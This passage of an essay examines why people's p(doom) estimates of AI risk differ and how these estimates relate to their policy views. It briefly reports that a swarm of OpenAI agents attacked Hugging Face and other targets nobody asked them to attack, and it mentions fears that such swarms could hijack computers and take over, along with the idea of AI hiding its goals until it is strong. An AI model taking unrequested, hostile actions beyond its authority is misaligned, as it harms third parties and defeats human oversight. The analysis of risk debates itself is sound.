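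Later research has found less expressive responding on some other subjects. Berinsky (2018), in *Telling the Truth about Believing the Lies?*, tried several ways of getting people to say what they really thought about two rumours, that Barack Obama is a Muslim and that people in the federal government knew about the attacks of 11 September 2001 in advance. Hardly anyone who had endorsed a rumour gave it up. This may be because few people have a firm opinion about past unemployment figures, so a dollar can be enough to change their answer, while someone who has repeated a rumour for years may well believe it.

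Answers about p(doom) could resemble either case. A member of the public who has never thought about AI risk and ticks "very likely" on a questionnaire because she dislikes technology billionaires is like the partisan guessing at unemployment figures. A researcher who has argued for years that AI will probably kill everyone is more like Berinsky's believers, because a small payment probably wouldn't change his answer. This comparison concerns only how firmly he holds his view, not whether it is true. Expressive responding might therefore be more common in opinion polls than among the prominent people whose figures appear in newspapers, although prominent people also have larger audiences to please.

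Paying for accuracy is also much harder with p(doom), because nobody could collect the payment after an extinction. Researchers could pay for accurate forecasts about nearer events, such as whether AI will cause a major accident by 2030, to see whether payment brings the two sides' forecasts closer together. But a person could forecast those events honestly and still exaggerate p(doom).

### What nobody has tested

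None of these experiments concerned AI, and no published experiment seems to have given people a new stake, remedy or audience and then measured whether their p(doom) changed. Field's experiment and the Harvard survey were about whether arguments change people's minds, not whether wishes or loyalties do.

The analogy with party politics is also uncertain. Americans have had decades to learn what a good Republican or Democrat thinks about taxes and climate change. The right view of superintelligence for either is less obvious, and party loyalty gives people little guidance where the parties have not taken clear positions. The groups that matter for p(doom) may be much smaller, such as the staff of a laboratory, the readers of a forum or the members of a university club, and results from national samples may not apply to them. A small group can put more pressure on its members because they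 all know each other, but it may also value accuracy and reward members who change their minds.

### How a number sorts people into camps

Some of the strongest complaints about treating p(doom) as a sign of group loyalty come from people who take AI risk seriously. One complaint is that people now use someone's p(doom) as a reason to stop listening to them. Those with a high figure say that anyone with a low one hasn't understood the problem, those with a low figure say that anyone with a high one has lost touch with reality, and each side advises its members to ignore the other.

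When people choose whom they discuss AI with, groups' average estimates can move apart even if no individual changes their mind. Suppose five friends who discuss AI have estimates of 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 80%, an average of 33%. If the two with the lowest estimates get tired of being dismissed and leave, the average rises to 50%. The remaining three now hear only from people with estimates of 20% or more, which may push their own estimates up. If the two who left join a group of sceptics, they may hear only arguments for lower estimates. An outsider who compares the groups will see a sharp division that looks like the result of group loyalty, although it began when two people changed groups.

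Others in the same community think that anxiety explains the popularity of p(doom) better than tribal feeling does. Frightened people want to know how frightened others are, and a single number is the quickest answer. It also fits into a short post or a conversation at a noisy party, unlike an explanation of how AI might go wrong. On this view, people may ask for the number for innocent reasons and only later use it to decide who is on their side.

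Another complaint is that the number expresses a general mood about AI and is barely a prediction. Someone gloomy about technology might say 60% and a cheerful colleague 2%, when neither could say what they would expect to see if the other were right. In that case, neither may have a stable credence. Bullock's results for "don't know" answers show how easily the gap between their numbers could be mistaken for a disagreement. For many people, a range such as "somewhere between 5% and 40%" would be more honest, and it would make them harder to sort into camps.

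### Deferring to people one trusts

A person who adopts her group's p(doom) may be deferring to others' judgement rather than showing loyalty. Most people have no time to study AI alignment, so it is reasonable for them to rely on someone who has studied it. A doctor who takes her view of AI from a friend whose judgement has been good on other subjects may end up closer to the truth than if she had spent a weekend on the arguments herself. Deference might also explain why forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study gave so much weight to whether people on their own side changed their minds.

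Loyalty and deference are hard to tell apart from outside, because both the loyal member and the deferential one will revise their estimates when the group's leading thinkers do. But evidence that the group's past forecasts about AI were poor gives the deferential member a reason to rely on the group less, and it gives the loyal member no such reason, since she doesn't follow the group for its accuracy. If both answer anonymously, the deferential member should also give the same figure as before, while the loyal one may not.

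Deference makes p(doom) figures harder to learn from. If ten people in a group say 20%, but nine of them took the figure from the tenth, an observer has only one independent estimate. Those nine people may be sensible to defer, but counting their answers separately would make the evidence look much stronger than it is. The same is true of ten sceptics who all rely on one well-known sceptic. Surveys of p(doom) seldom show how many respondents worked out the figure for themselves.

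### Whether a motive counts against an estimate

People on both sides use findings like these against their opponents. They accuse pessimists of wanting to belong or feel important, and optimists of wanting to keep their salaries or avoid regulation. The most common of these accusations is that AI companies are acting out of self-interest. Such an accusation may be true, but it isn't evidence about AI. Whether AI will cause a catastrophe depends on what people build and how it behaves, so someone who says 20% to impress friends may still be correct.

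A motive does matter to someone who has nothing to go on except the speaker's word. Suppose you think it equally likely that the risk is high or low, and an expert tells you that it is low. If she would say so 90% of the time when the risk is low and 30% of the time when it is high, you should now be 75% confident that it is low:

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75

Then you discover that she owns shares in an AI company and would have said "low" 90% of the time whether the risk was low or high. Her statement is therefore not evidence in either direction, so your confidence should return to 50% but not fall below it. People who expose an opponent's motive often make the mistake of treating a reason to ignore the opponent as a reason to believe the opposite.

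If an expert also gives an argument, readers can check it whatever the expert's motive. LeCun's claim that good AI systems could stop rogue ones is no more or less plausible because he founded an AI company, and Yampolskiy's claim that nobody can guarantee permanent control doesn't depend on how he feels about the future. A speaker's motive may be a reason to check the argument more carefully, particularly for evidence the speaker left out.

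Motives matter more for predicting whether the dispute will end. If the man at 0.1% holds his estimate because he dislikes regulation, more evidence about AI may do little to change it, even though the estimate is a belief and the evidence bears directly on it. Evidence can't settle the dispute as Stevenson hoped if the belief rests on the attitude, because he will resist each new fact as he did the last.

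## Public figures whose estimates and policies come apart

Public figures in the AI debate often state a risk, recommend a policy and give reasons for it. Comparing the statements of two people who disagree can show what separates them, or at least rule out some explanations. Their reasons may be incomplete or insincere, but critics can still ask what else each speaker would have to believe or want if those reasons were true.

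### Similar estimates, opposed policies

Dario Amodei puts the chance of a catastrophic outcome from AI at 10–25%, and his company, Anthropic, builds some of the most capable AI systems in the world. Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt. In 2023 she put the chance of the worst outcomes, such as extinction or the collapse of society, at 20–40%. She gave another 40–50% to lesser disasters, such as mass unemployment or AI-enabled authoritarian rule. Amodei's "catastrophic" might include some of these lesser disasters, which would make their estimates further apart than they look. But Elmore would seek a pause even at 5%, which is half of Amodei's lowest figure.

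Amodei explains his position by citing both the benefits of AI and the behaviour of rivals. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), he writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Carla would accept the risk for a similar reason. But Amodei also argues that refusing to build AI might leave it to authoritarian governments, so, like Eve, he may think that stopping unilaterally would not lower the risk.

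In a second essay, on 30 November, Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes him giving a further reason, which is that he believes people can build AI safely and that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. This is compatible with his estimate of a 10–25% chance of catastrophe. He also says that the right choices could make the risks "very small", so most of the 10–25% may come from the chance that companies or governments choose badly.

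We can't tell which of these reasons Amodei would have to give up before he supported a pause. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi wants him to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined, a question Zvi credits to Scott Alexander. If Amodei said yes, his opposition would depend on what rivals would do. If he said no, it would depend on AI's benefits or on his confidence that Anthropic can build AI safely. Zvi presumes he would say no.

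Elon Musk gives a p(doom) of about 20% and signed a 2023 open letter calling for a pause, but now leads SpaceXAI, a competitor of Anthropic and OpenAI. He may have changed his mind. He may also think that a pause would be best but that, without one, competing is better than staying out. In that case, his decision to compete reflects neither a lower estimate nor a greater tolerance for risk.

### When human control is not the goal

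Some people oppose a halt because they don't think losing control to AI would be so bad. One commenter on a forum where many people worry about AI says they differ from that community at least as much in their underlying beliefs and values as in their overall risk estimate. The commenter would accept a noticeably higher risk for faster progress, is largely comfortable with human disempowerment, and considers insisting on human control an arbitrary preference for our own species.

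For this person, much of what Christiano counts as an AI takeover might not be a loss, so evidence that a takeover is likely might not change their policy. But the commenter also has unusual beliefs about the danger. They doubt that an AI would pretend to share human goals until it was strong enough to act against us, and they think peace depends less on shared values than on whether people and AI systems have reasons to compromise. Correcting those beliefs might change their policy even if their values stayed the same.

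Another commenter opposes strict controls partly because AI systems that don't share our goals would probably still matter morally, so a civilisation of them might not be much worse than a human one. The commenter also argues that everyone alive today will die of old age anyway if nobody develops a cure. A critic replied that whoever builds AGI gambles with other people's lives without their consent. The commenter answered that whoever stops AGI also decides for everyone else, who will then die of ageing. The critic thinks creating a danger is morally different from preventing someone from creating it, and no forecast about AI would settle whether that is right.

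The view that succession by AI would be welcome still depends on some factual beliefs, particularly about whether AI systems could be conscious. Someone who is happy for machines to inherit the world because they expect the machines to have rich lives might change their mind if they learned that the machines would feel nothing.

Another forum exchange began as a disagreement over policy and turned out to be about an unexpected factual question. One participant thought accidentally making a pause permanent was a greater danger than not pausing. A more worried opponent asked how likely doom would be if AI systems did not care about humans. The first participant put the chance of extinction in the next 100 years at 65% if no AI cared about us at all, which was higher than the opponent's own figure for extinction.

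They disagreed about whether AI systems would care about people. The first participant's estimate fell to 25% if a few systems cared, or if many cared a little, as people care about wildlife. The opponent didn't expect even that much care on Earth by default, and doubted that current training methods would produce it, however much companies spent on them. So the more worried participant had the lower estimate of what uncaring AI would do.

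### Different estimates, shared policies

*AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* predict very different futures, but Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* lists several policies that both sides support. These include audits, protection for whistleblowers, legal protection for independent safety researchers, and more technical expertise in government. Both sides also want developers to treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and both think it is generally good for AI to spread through the economy.

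Some of this agreement is conditional. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the results would not be normal at all if AI able to do virtually everything people can do arrived within the next decade, but they don't expect that to happen. Although the two groups also disagree about whether automating AI research would cause a rapid jump in capabilities, all of them want governments to watch for one happening in secret.

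The two groups agree on such mild measures, but they may still have different thresholds for action. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, now wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible.

Elmore argues that people don't need to be nearly certain of doom to support even a pause. She gives a 10–15% chance that nothing very bad will happen, perhaps because language models turn out to be aligned by default or progress stalls. She doesn't think admitting this weakens her case. Governments regulate the hygiene of sandwich sellers, although any one sandwich from a dirty kitchen probably won't poison anybody.

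Elmore also suspects that some people in AI safety give a p(doom) above 90% because they are libertarians and would feel entitled to interfere with developers only if doom were almost certain. If she is right, their attitude to government has raised their estimates, whereas solution aversion would have lowered them. A reader objected that people in AI safety often say a risk of 1%, 5% or 10% is enough to take seriously, and couldn't find anyone dismissing a 10–25% risk on libertarian grounds. Elmore named no examples, so her explanation is speculative.

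By her account, her own estimate for the worst outcomes rose to about 60%, partly because of advances in AI and political events but mainly because she had felt frightened and powerless every day. She wanted a pause both before and after the change, which fits her 5% threshold because both estimates are far above it.

Such alliances can break down over stronger policies. Another forum writer observed that people with a p(doom) of 10% had been natural allies of people above 80%, but that the regulation the 80% group considers sufficient might look to the 10% group like a cause of catastrophe. In the 10% group's view, it could lead to a totalitarian government or give control of the technology to officials who are worse at alignment than the companies are.

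People may agree more easily on a short pause. In one discussion, two people used the pre-pandemic death rate, about 0.7% a year, to measure the harm of delaying AI's medical benefits by a year. (Bostrom's model assumes a higher death rate, so a pause would have to reduce the risk by more to be worthwhile.) One of the two expected a pause around the arrival of AGI to improve the odds of avoiding doom by at least ten percentage points. The other, whose p(doom) was not much above 10%, couldn't expect such a large improvement but thought 0.7 points was plausible. They still disagreed about whether anyone had explained how the pause would help.

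### The calls to slow down in 2026

Amodei's position changed during 2026. In January, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he called for intervening "as surgically as possible". He already believed, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported, that the world was considerably closer to real danger than in 2023. So believing that the danger had grown had not been enough to make him call for a slowdown.

On 28 July, employees of several leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories, including Amodei. Willison (2026) put the total at 1,324 by 2 August and lists OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories.

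The letter asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary, but it didn't ask for an immediate slowdown, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The text, which appears in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, warns that companies may be close to automating AI research and that nobody can easily predict how much this will speed up progress. Signing the letter is weak evidence of a person's p(doom), since even an optimist might want the option of slowing down.

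In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Zvi argues that the letter's supporters and opponents mostly want AI to progress at similar speeds. Opponents want progress that is fast by historical standards, and most supporters would accept that but want to avoid a sudden leap far beyond it. If he is right, much of the dispute is about whether such a leap is coming.

Amodei's September essay went further and said that companies must slow down. It gave two recent developments as reasons:

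- AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors.
- In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face and other targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

He also explained why he saw little point in a pause in 2023. Models then were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers could have learned little from them about controlling dangerous AI. Researchers can learn from today's models both how to build AI well and what can go wrong, and he thinks an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk. He therefore expects a delay to reduce risk by more than he expected in 2023. He doesn't mention any change in his values,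 and he gives no p(doom), so we can't tell whether his overall estimate has risen.

Another possible explanation is that Amodei had wanted a slowdown earlier and waited until he thought one was achievable. Alberto points out in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the timing was favourable, because Coxon's resignation had made the public more worried and American companies were far enough ahead to slow down without losing their lead over China.

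The table gives the main reactions, mostly from *Should frontier AI development slow down?* in The Indian Express. Alberto reports Xi Jinping's reaction. Kumari (2026) describes Altman's fears in *AI slow down*, and Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports Musk's later remark.

| Who | Response | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | agreed, and promised outside evaluators similar access | people could lose control of AI, or one person or company could gain too much power |
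| Elon Musk, SpaceXAI | agreed, but later said that research was unlikely to slow | said only that Amodei was right |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | agreed with the direction | wants an industry-wide standards body |
| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | backed outside evaluators | a handful of organisations must not control AI |
| Donald Trump | refused | the United States must stay ahead of China |
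| David Sacks, investor | criticised the plan | companies can simply agree not to build superintelligence |
| Aidan Gomez, Cohere | criticised the plan | dominant companies would set the rules for everyone |
| Xi Jinping | rejected it | called it a "Cold War playbook" |

Most of the critics' reasons are not about how dangerous AI is. Gomez could have the same p(doom) as Amodei and still object to large companies writing the rules. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, Trump did dispute the danger, calling fear of AI a "hoax". But he also thinks that "whoever wins AI wins", so convincing him of the danger might not change his policy.

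The New Indian Express also describes a mathematical model, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, of a race between a leader and a laggard. The outcome depends on the gap between them, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control, and how sure they are that there is a prize. In some cases both prefer to pause, but each fears that the other will keep going. In others the laggard would use the leader's pause to catch up. Amodei assumes the second case in his essay and proposes to keep China behind by restricting its supply of chips. In the model, though, the laggard stops racing when it fears catastrophe more, not when it has fewer chips. Two leaders with the same p(doom) and the same values could therefore choose opposite policies because they expect different behavior from a rival.

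The AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, disagrees with Amodei about China and about how long safety research will take. Its *How to pace the US frontier* argues that a US slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to draw on. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require an international agreement. He wants a pause now partly to show China that the United States is serious. His recommendation also depends on what he expects China to do. If China were determined to race anyway, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing.

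### Whether the warnings are marketing

Shortly before Amodei's essay, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said AI companies were stressing security problems because they planned to sell security products. "What better way to create demand than to create a problem?" he asked. If he is right, those companies' executives may not believe their own warnings.

Other critics accept that the warnings may be sincere. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. He adds in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei is not worried enough to delay the sale. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that strict rules would crush smaller companies, which couldn't afford to comply. Both objections could be sound even if Amodei's p(doom) is what he says it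 is.

Some of his proposals would be awkward for Anthropic. He wants the government to be able to block both the training and the release of dangerous models, states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and companies to be liable for harm even if they followed the rules. A company that wanted only to protect itself would more likely ask for a single national law and a shield against lawsuits. But large companies can bear these burdens more easily than small ones, so the charge that Anthropic would benefit could still be true.

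Actions that cost money are better evidence of sincerity than warnings. OpenAI paused training of its most capable model, GPT-6 Astra, for a little over two weeks and held back its largest planned training run. These steps were expensive for a company in a close race, and OpenAI would have had little reason to take them if it were only advertising its product. But its agents had just broken into another company's computers, and another attack could have brought lawsuits or new laws. The pause is therefore good evidence that OpenAI feared further incidents, but it reveals little about whether its leaders expect AI to kill everyone.

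Anthropic's record is mixed. Amodei says it has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and Zvi agrees that it sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the short term. According to The American Conservative, Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. The size of the contract suggests that it is more than a gesture, but it also gives Accenture a reason to please Anthropic. Zvi adds that AI companies have not given evaluators all the access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

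How much a restriction slows AI is a separate question from how sincerely someone supports it. Lifland's group used a model of AI progress to estimate the effect of several restrictions that Amodei proposed or adopted. A waiting period here is a time when a company can't use a much more capable new model to improve later ones.

| Restriction | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60–90 days | about 2 months to fully automated AI research |
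| Waiting period of 14 days, kept up throughout | about 2 weeks to fully automated AI research |
| Starting one large training run six weeks late | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |

The estimates are very uncertain, and Lifland thinks the last one is slightly too low. Anthropic has committed to the 14-day period only as an experiment. If the estimates are roughly right, delaying a training run by six weeks could cost a company a lot of money and barely slow the arrival of dangerous AI. Someone who made that sacrifice might be sincere about the risk and still fall far short of the policy that Lifland or Elmore wants.

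## Questions that separate estimates from preferences

Zvi's question about a pause that everyone joined was for Amodei, but other people have proposed questions that could help in any dispute over AI risk. A good question should distinguish Ann's imaginary dispute with Ben, over how much a delay would cut the risk, from her imaginary dispute with Carla, over how large a cut would justify the delay.

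### The least policy that would be enough

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, dislikes p(doom). He suggests instead asking people what "minimum necessary and sufficient policy" they think would prevent extinction, which turns the conversation towards possible actions. One supporter of discussing policies recalled a fruitless argument about free speech that ended in quick agreement once the participants described the rules they wanted on social media.

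Critics on LessWrong replied that the question doesn't specify whose policy it means. It could mean a United Nations treaty, American regulation or a change of heart among the leaders of the top laboratories. Someone might think careful developers would be enough to keep everyone safe, but that no regulator could make them careful. There may also be no single policy that is both necessary and sufficient, because several weak measures could work together, or either of two strong ones could work alone.

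The question also treats prevention as all or nothing. Suppose two people agree that licensing AI developers would leave a 5% risk and that a worldwide ban would leave 1%. If only one of them thinks 5% is low enough to count as prevention, she will name licensing and the other will name the ban. They will seem to disagree about what works, although they differ only in how much risk they find acceptable.

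A defender of the question compared it to asking how to fix a door, where "replace the hinge" is a useful answer even if nobody adds that it might fail. But history is much harder to predict than a door repair. In 1920, nobody could have named the minimum policy that would stop Germany from invading France in the next fifty years.

Another participant proposed asking which policy would remove preventing extinction from AI from civilisation's top priorities. This question allows for some remaining risk, but the answer depends on how large the other dangers are. The Forecasting Research Institute found that if AI advances rapidly, experts attribute about two thirds of this century's risk of global catastrophe to AI. By that estimate, a policy would have to halve the risk from AI to make it no greater than all the other risks combined.

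Critics also pointed out that people's answers depend on the same assumptions about AI as their p(doom). Someone who expects any superintelligence to escape control will name a permanent halt, but a listener who doubts that expectation won't learn the reasons for it. The question also doesn't separate Ann from Carla, because they could name the same policy as the least that would work even though Carla wouldn't want it.

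### Risk under each policy

Asking for the risk under several named policies is more informative. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) describes five situations, ranging from strong support for safety work to almost none. He puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% in the best situation and 75% in the worst. A reader who thinks the risk is 5% in every situation can see that they disagree with him about how much safety work matters.

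Surveys can ask the same thing. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the views of 272 experts on 24 kinds of risk over the next five years. Harm counted as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion. The experts put the chance of catastrophic harm at 10% or more for 18 of the risks if current trends continued. With safeguards they considered pragmatic, the chance stayed above 10% for only five, including dangerous AI capabilities and the concentration of power. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a narrower survey, in which 46 experts and 22 other forecasters estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic under different AI capabilities and safeguards.

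These questions would separate Ann from Ben, since Ann would report a cut of 5 percentage points and Ben a cut of 0.5. But the wording matters. As with the six-month pause in the 2023 study, the risk *if* a policy happens can differ from the risk the policy would *cause*. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* discusses this problem in prediction markets. Suppose governments will pause AI only after a serious accident:

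- If there is no accident, there will be no pause, and the risk of catastrophe is 5%.
- If there is an accident, the risk would be 30% without a pause and 20% with one, and governments will pause.

Someone who believes all this should put the risk at 20% with a pause and 5% without one. A listener could conclude that a pause raises the risk, although the speaker thinks it would cut the risk by 10 points. To avoid this, the questioner can ask people to imagine that governments adopt a pause tomorrow for a reason unrelated to news about AI.

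### The smallest cut worth the cost

None of these questions would separate Ann from Carla, because both would say that the delay cuts the risk by 5 points. The questioner needs to ask for their action thresholds. Growiec and Prettner asked how much risk an imaginary planner would tolerate, but the questioner can ask a real person something similar: "What is the smallest cut in extinction risk that would make you accept this delay?"

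The questioner should specify the harm from the delay, for instance that it would postpone a cure for most cancers by three years. If people have to imagine what the delay would do, their thresholds may differ only because they expect different benefits from AI. People also find small probabilities hard to think about, so a series of choices may work better than an open question. For example, the questioner could ask whether they would accept the delay if it cut the risk by 10 percentage points, then by 1, then by 0.1. Someone who refuses at every figure, or accepts at every figure, isn't weighing the reduction in risk against the delay.

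Someone who has already picked a side can choose a threshold to suit it. One way to check for this is to ask the same question about an asteroid. Suppose astronomers agree on the chance that it will hit, and diverting it would postpone the same cure by the same three years. Someone who would accept that delay to remove a 1% risk from the asteroid, but would delay AI only for a 5-percentage-point cut in risk, must have some other objection to delaying AI. Nobody seems to have tried this check in a study of AI risk.

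### Double crux

The methods so far require a questioner who knows what to ask. In "double crux", the two people look for the question themselves. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that teaches reasoning, developed the method for its workshops. A double crux is a statement that one person believes and the other doesn't, and each would change their view of the main question if they changed their mind about that statement.

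CFAR's example is an argument over whether schoolchildren should wear uniforms. One person believes that uniforms make it harder for rich and poor pupils to judge each other by their clothes, and would stop supporting uniforms if this were false. The other doubts it, but would support uniforms if it were true. They now agree on what would settle the argument. To find a shared crux like this, CFAR tells people to define their terms, list their cruxes separately, compare lists, and then imagine each answer being true to check that it would change their minds.

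Ann and Ben have a perfect double crux, which is whether the delay would cut the risk by more than one point. Ann and Carla already agree about the cut, but they might still find a double crux in the benefits of AI if Carla's threshold depends on cures that Ann doesn't expect.

The method suits differences in belief better than differences in attitude. CFAR lists confidence in objective truth among the method's requirements, and holds that even the question of whether orange is better than green has an answer, though perhaps nobody can find it. Stevenson would have said that two people who disagree about that question might simply like different colours.

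Another objection is that double cruxes are rare. Most people's views on a hard subject rest on many considerations, so no single one would change their minds, and two people are even less likely to share a crux. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study supports this objection for p(doom), since even its best near-term questions barely narrowed the typical gap. The critic who raised the objection recommends a looser method he has seen good philosophers use, in which each person names the considerations that most affect their confidence and they discuss these in order of how likely each is to change someone's mind.

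An instructor who had taught double crux replied that single cruxes are more common than people expect, particularly when two people with similar goals disagree about what to do. In one of his examples, based on a real conversation, a man accepted every argument about the harm of global warming but saw little point in cutting emissions because he thought only geoengineering, large-scale intervention in the climate, could now help. A p(doom) dispute could depend on a similar hidden assumption if one person, like Eve, thinks extra time would be useless. But the instructor also found the method hard to use, and the evidence on both sides is anecdotal. Sabien still calls the method preliminary in *Double Crux*, a later version for CFAR's handbook.

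### Why nobody can collect on doom

All these methods rely on people to answer honestly. Forecasters usually encourage honesty with a scoring rule, which rewards people according to the probability they gave to what actually happened. *Strategy-Proof Prediction Markets* (2012) defines a scoring rule as proper if a forecaster who cares only about her average reward can never gain by misreporting her belief. One such rule gives her the logarithm of the probability she assigned to the outcome. If she believes the chance of an event is p and reports q, her expected score is

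p × log q + (1 − p) × log(1 − q)

which is highest when q = p. But if the event is human extinction, she will never receive the first part. What remains is (1 − p) × log(1 − q), which is highest when q = 0. The table gives the expected scores, with natural logarithms, for a woman who believes the risk is 20%. Scores are negative, so the best is the one closest to zero or above it.

| What she reports | Expected score if she is always there to collect | Expected score if she collects only if humanity survives |
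|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.50 | −0.18 |
| 5% | −0.64 | −0.04 |
| 0% | minus infinity | 0 |

A rule that rewards honesty about rain therefore rewards everyone, whatever they believe, for saying that extinction is impossible.

One way around this is to pay the pessimist in advance. The economist Bryan Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100 in 2017, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 2030. But Caplan (2017) called it mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, the rate at which $100 would double over the same period. Yudkowsky commented that the bet didn't necessarily express a strong opinion. He had been joking about using Caplan's record of winning bets to save the world.

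*Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) describes a second bet on the same terms, with Greg Colbourn. Caplan paid Colbourn $250 and will receive $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives until 2030. That would double Caplan's money in less than four years, a return of at least 19% a year. If Colbourn can borrow from a bank at 8%, the bank loan is a better deal for him however likely doom is, because he would have to repay either debt only if the world survived. Similarly, if Caplan would otherwise have saved the $250 until 2030, he should prefer the bet to a savings account at any p(doom), since both are useless to him if everyone dies.

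Such bets can still attract publicity or raise money. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* describes one in which the sceptic wanted more money to donate to animal welfare. Colbourn put the chance of doom at about 90% if AGI arrived, and he expected AGI within five years. The sceptic put the risk of extinction at one in ten million a year. Readers couldn't work out either figure from the terms of the bet.

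Caplan adds that people who really expected doom would borrow heavily and enjoy their last years. But someone with a p(doom) of 20% still has an 80% chance of having to repay the debt, and may care more about preventing a catastrophe than about enjoying themselves.

Bets on earlier events avoid the problem. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan describes his bet with Karnofsky, who has long worried about AI risk. Karnofsky wins if the world economy changes dramatically by the end of 2044, for example if world output reaches at least four times an earlier level. He isn't sure whether such a change would be good or bad, so the bet is about AI's power rather than its danger. To connect it with p(doom), he and Caplan would also have to say how much the change would alter their estimates of the risk, and no bet would reward them for answering that honestly. Tetlock and colleagues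 (2022) also warn in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that good early indicators of long-run outcomes are hard to find.

One recommended method is reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say. If forecasters all expect the others to aim for accuracy, each does best by being accurate too. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, tested the method on questions whose answers later became known and found it as accurate as an ordinary scoring rule. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023) proposes a related method, a market that pays traders by comparing their forecasts with another forecast instead of the outcome. Reciprocal scoring may produce a good group forecast, but it is a poor way to study disagreement, because a forecaster who believes the risk is 20% and expects everyone else to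 say 1% earns the most by saying 1%.

### Evidence for and evidence against

Even an honest p(doom) doesn't reveal how much the speaker knows. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), recommends asking two further questions. How strong is the evidence that the catastrophe will happen, and how strong is the evidence that it won't? The answers give three numbers that add up to 1: certainty of catastrophe (C), certainty of no catastrophe (N), and ignorance (I). Lohn then defines:

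- Belief = C, the support for a catastrophe.
- Plausibility = 1 − N, whatever the evidence does not rule out.
- Probability = C / (C + N), which leaves ignorance out.

Lohn illustrates these with a die. You have seen three of its six sides, one with a star and two blank. Your Belief in rolling a star is 1/6, because you know of one star. The Plausibility is 4/6, because the three unseen sides could also all have stars. The probability is 1/3 if you assume that the unseen sides resemble the ones you have seen.

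Now suppose that two people both give a p(doom) of 20%:

| | C | N | I | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Second person | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.95 | 1% | 96% | 20% |

The first person thinks she has all the relevant evidence, while the second thinks he has hardly any. If research could reduce his ignorance, he has much more reason than she does to want a delay for it.

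People can also have the same Belief but very different probabilities. Lohn shows that the two groups in the 2023 study could both have had a Belief of 0.05%, even though the sceptics' probability was 0.1% and the concerned group's was 25%. Both groups would have C = 0.0005, but N would be 0.4995 for the sceptics and 0.0015 for the concerned group, so they would disagree only about the evidence against catastrophe. This is only a mathematical possibility, and Lohn thinks the groups' actual arguments suggest that their Beliefs differed too.

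The example also depends on how one converts ignorance into a probability. If we split each group's ignorance equally between catastrophe and no catastrophe, the sceptics' probability becomes 25% and the concerned group's 50%, so the gap shrinks from a factor of 250 to 2. Combining several experts' assessments is just as sensitive to assumptions. Lohn takes two independent experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the rest of their assessments is ignorance, their combined Belief in catastrophe is 32%. If the rest is certainty that no catastrophe will happen, their combined Belief is 3% or 4%, depending on the method.

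Lohn acknowledges that some methods of combining evidence give paradoxical results, and that people have less practice estimating Belief and Plausibility than estimating probability. But the two extra questions are useful even without the arithmetic. They can also reveal a difference in attitude that an action threshold misses. Two people with identical evidence may disagree because one thinks governments should act on anything plausible, while the other thinks they should wait for positive evidence.

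### An example conversation

Suppose Gina says her p(doom) is 20% and wants a halt, while Hugo says his is 0.1% and opposes one. They begin by defining doom. Gina meant losing control of AI by 2100, and Hugo meant extinction by 2030. For extinction by 2100, Gina says 12% and Hugo says 1%, so much of the original gap came from their different definitions.

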